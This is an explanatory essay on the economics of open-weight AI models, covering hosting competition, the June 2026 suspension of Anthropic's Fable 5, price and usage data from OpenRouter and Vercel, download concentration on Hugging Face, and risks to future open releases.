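Most users of large open models can rent access from a hosting company instead of owning a server. Nagle and Yue found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that customers could get DeepSeek-V3 from 16 competing hosts. OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model, was available only from OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

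Renting an open model gives a small business much of the bargaining power that comes with owning a copy. If one host raises its price, the business can move to another and keep the same model, so it doesn't have to rewrite its instructions or repeat its tests. Renters do have to trust the host with their data, so a household with private medical records may prefer to run a weaker model on its own laptop.

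### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. Kahn reported that the Commerce Department had used its powers over exports that affect national security.

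Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said a demonstration of the method had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The department lifted the controls on 30 June and access began to return the next day, as Stanciuc reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

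The order did not affect anyone running an open model on their own machines. Most of Anthropic's customers could also keep working, because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models and competitors were still selling theirs. These models may well have been better substitutes than an open model. In results that Moonshot AI published in July, Fable 5 scored 70 on a coding test called DeepSWE. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model, scored 59, and the open model GLM-5.2 scored 46. Kimi K3 scored 67.5, but Moonshot unveiled it only after the suspension had ended.

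Open models would have mattered far more if the order had covered every leading American model, because foreign customers would then have needed one that the US government couldn't switch off. Customers who rented an open model from an American host might still have lost access, since the government could have ordered the host to stop serving foreigners. A copy on a server in their own country would have kept working if someone had already set it up. A hospital that only started looking for eight B300 chips on 13 June might well have regained access to Fable 5 before finding them.

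### Low prices and low revenue

Nagle and Yue used data from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to more than 500 models and handled just under 1% of the market. Between May and September 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, or 87% less. Open models scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but they processed only about 21% of the tokens and earned 4% of the revenue. Open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models of similar price and measured ability.

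Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on both GPQA and a coding test at about a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue calculated that if customers had always switched when an open model was cheaper and better on a benchmark, their bills would have fallen by about 71%, which would amount to $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025.

That figure is too high if customers had good reasons to stay. Nagle and Yue mention possible reasons such as the cost of switching, having a large supplier that can be held legally responsible, and qualities that benchmarks don't measure. They also met people who wrongly believed that using an open model would expose their data to competitors. Their study can't separate the good reasons from the mistakes. Nagle also works with the Linux Foundation, which promotes open source software, though he and Yue are candid about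 how uncertain the estimate is.

They also estimated that users of open models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more if no open models had existed, because closed models could be cheap too. This estimate assumes that closed models' prices would have stayed the same. If companies keep prices down because customers could switch to an open model, then even people who never use open models benefit from them. In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, the blogger Alderson argues that open models restrain the leading companies in this way, much as generic drugs restrain the price of branded ones.

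Nagle and Yue think open models probably hold down the prices of closed ones, but nobody has measured this effect. Prices within each family of models hardly changed during their study, so there is little sign that closed companies were responding to each new open model. A better test would track the prices of closed models after an equally capable open model appeared, and compare them with the prices of closed models that had no such rival.

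Other studies also found that open models are cheap and that low prices alone don't win customers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same ability. In *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, a model that was 10% cheaper typically had only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This compares different models, so it doesn't show how customers would react if one model's price changed.

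### Rapid growth in 2026

Use of open models has since grown quickly, at least among developers who can switch models easily. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives figures from the company's gateway, which passes requests from applications to models. The investor Tunguz gives a more recent figure for open models' share on OpenRouter.

| Source | Period | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending |
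|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21% | 4% |
| Vercel | April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| Tunguz, OpenRouter | June 2026 | 69% | Not given |

Open models processed a record 62% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, which warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Data from the payments company Ramp suggest that businesses in general are adopting open models much more slowly. In July, 6.1% of Ramp's customers that bought AI paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). Both can be true if a few companies send enormous numbers of requests to open models while most businesses keep their subscriptions to closed ones.

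Revenue is the better guide to market power, and the change in revenue is smaller. Vercel's figures imply that a token from an open model cost at most a tenth as much as one from a closed model in June, and about 18% as much in July. Customers may have begun to trust open models with harder work and to pay more for it. Tunguz estimates that the typical open model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2 in July, although the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. Open models have made routine AI work inexpensive, but closed models still receive more than 90% of the spending on Vercel's gateway.

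### Who makes the models that people download

Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately doesn't appear in any of these figures. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) instead analyzed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell sharply as volunteers and small groups adapted Stable Diffusion, an open model that makes images. Developers outside the top 20 went from about 20% of downloads to more than half, even when the researchers credited each adapted version to the maker of the original model.

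This is good evidence that open weights let many more people help make AI tools, but weaker evidence about who controls the most capable models, because a small image tool counts as much as DeepSeek-R1. Half of the downloads in 2025 were of models with about 406 million parameters or fewer, small enough to run on a phone. The average downloaded model had 20.8 billion parameters because a minority of users downloaded huge ones. In Nagle and Yue's data, every heavily used model came from a company.

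Concentration also began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team accounted for 14% of downloads of models less than a year old, and Chinese developers overtook American ones, 17.1% to 15.8%. Three groups that convert other developers' models to run on ordinary computers made up over 22%. Their work lets people with little hardware use large models, but they depend on a few companies for models to convert.

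Between 2022 and 2025, the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% to 39%, so people had less information about how their models were made.

### Whether the next version will come

The holder of a downloaded model can keep it for good, give it access to new documents or train it on recent events, but can't turn it into a next-generation model. Nearly everyone depends on the publisher for that, and the publisher may stop releasing its models openly.

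Some developers already withhold the weights of their newer models. Alderson reports that Meta, whose Llama models once led the field, has not released the weights of its newer Muse Spark models. Alibaba increasingly offers new models only through its API, at least at first. Some licences have also become stricter. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.6 requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently if they use it. DeepSeek, however, has made its terms more permissive.

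Governments could also interrupt the supply of new open models. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open source releases and promises simpler licensing for open source exports. Current open models would therefore stay available, but officials could still use the licensing requirement to delay or refuse the release of a future model.

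The United States could restrict the use of Chinese models. As Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* points out, Chinese developers dominate open weights. A ban wouldn't erase copies Americans had already downloaded, and Amodei doubts that it would stop attackers. Hospitals and businesses would obey it, so lawful users would be the most likely to lose their open models.

New suppliers have made users somewhat less dependent on China. In July, the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, under a standard open source licence. The French company Mistral released the trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo completed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with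 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, but Ergo cost a tenth as much. Like other cloud providers, Amazon also profits from selling the computing power that such models need.

When a publisher closes its next version, software users are better able to respond than users of an AI model, because the engineers behind a fork such as Valkey can improve the last open code a little every week. A fork of Kimi K3 could also gain new skills gradually, but to keep up with the frontier, its backers would have to train a new model every year or so, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more each time. A group of governments or large companies could afford that if they shared the cost, but hobbyists and universities could not, even if many of them had copies of the weights.
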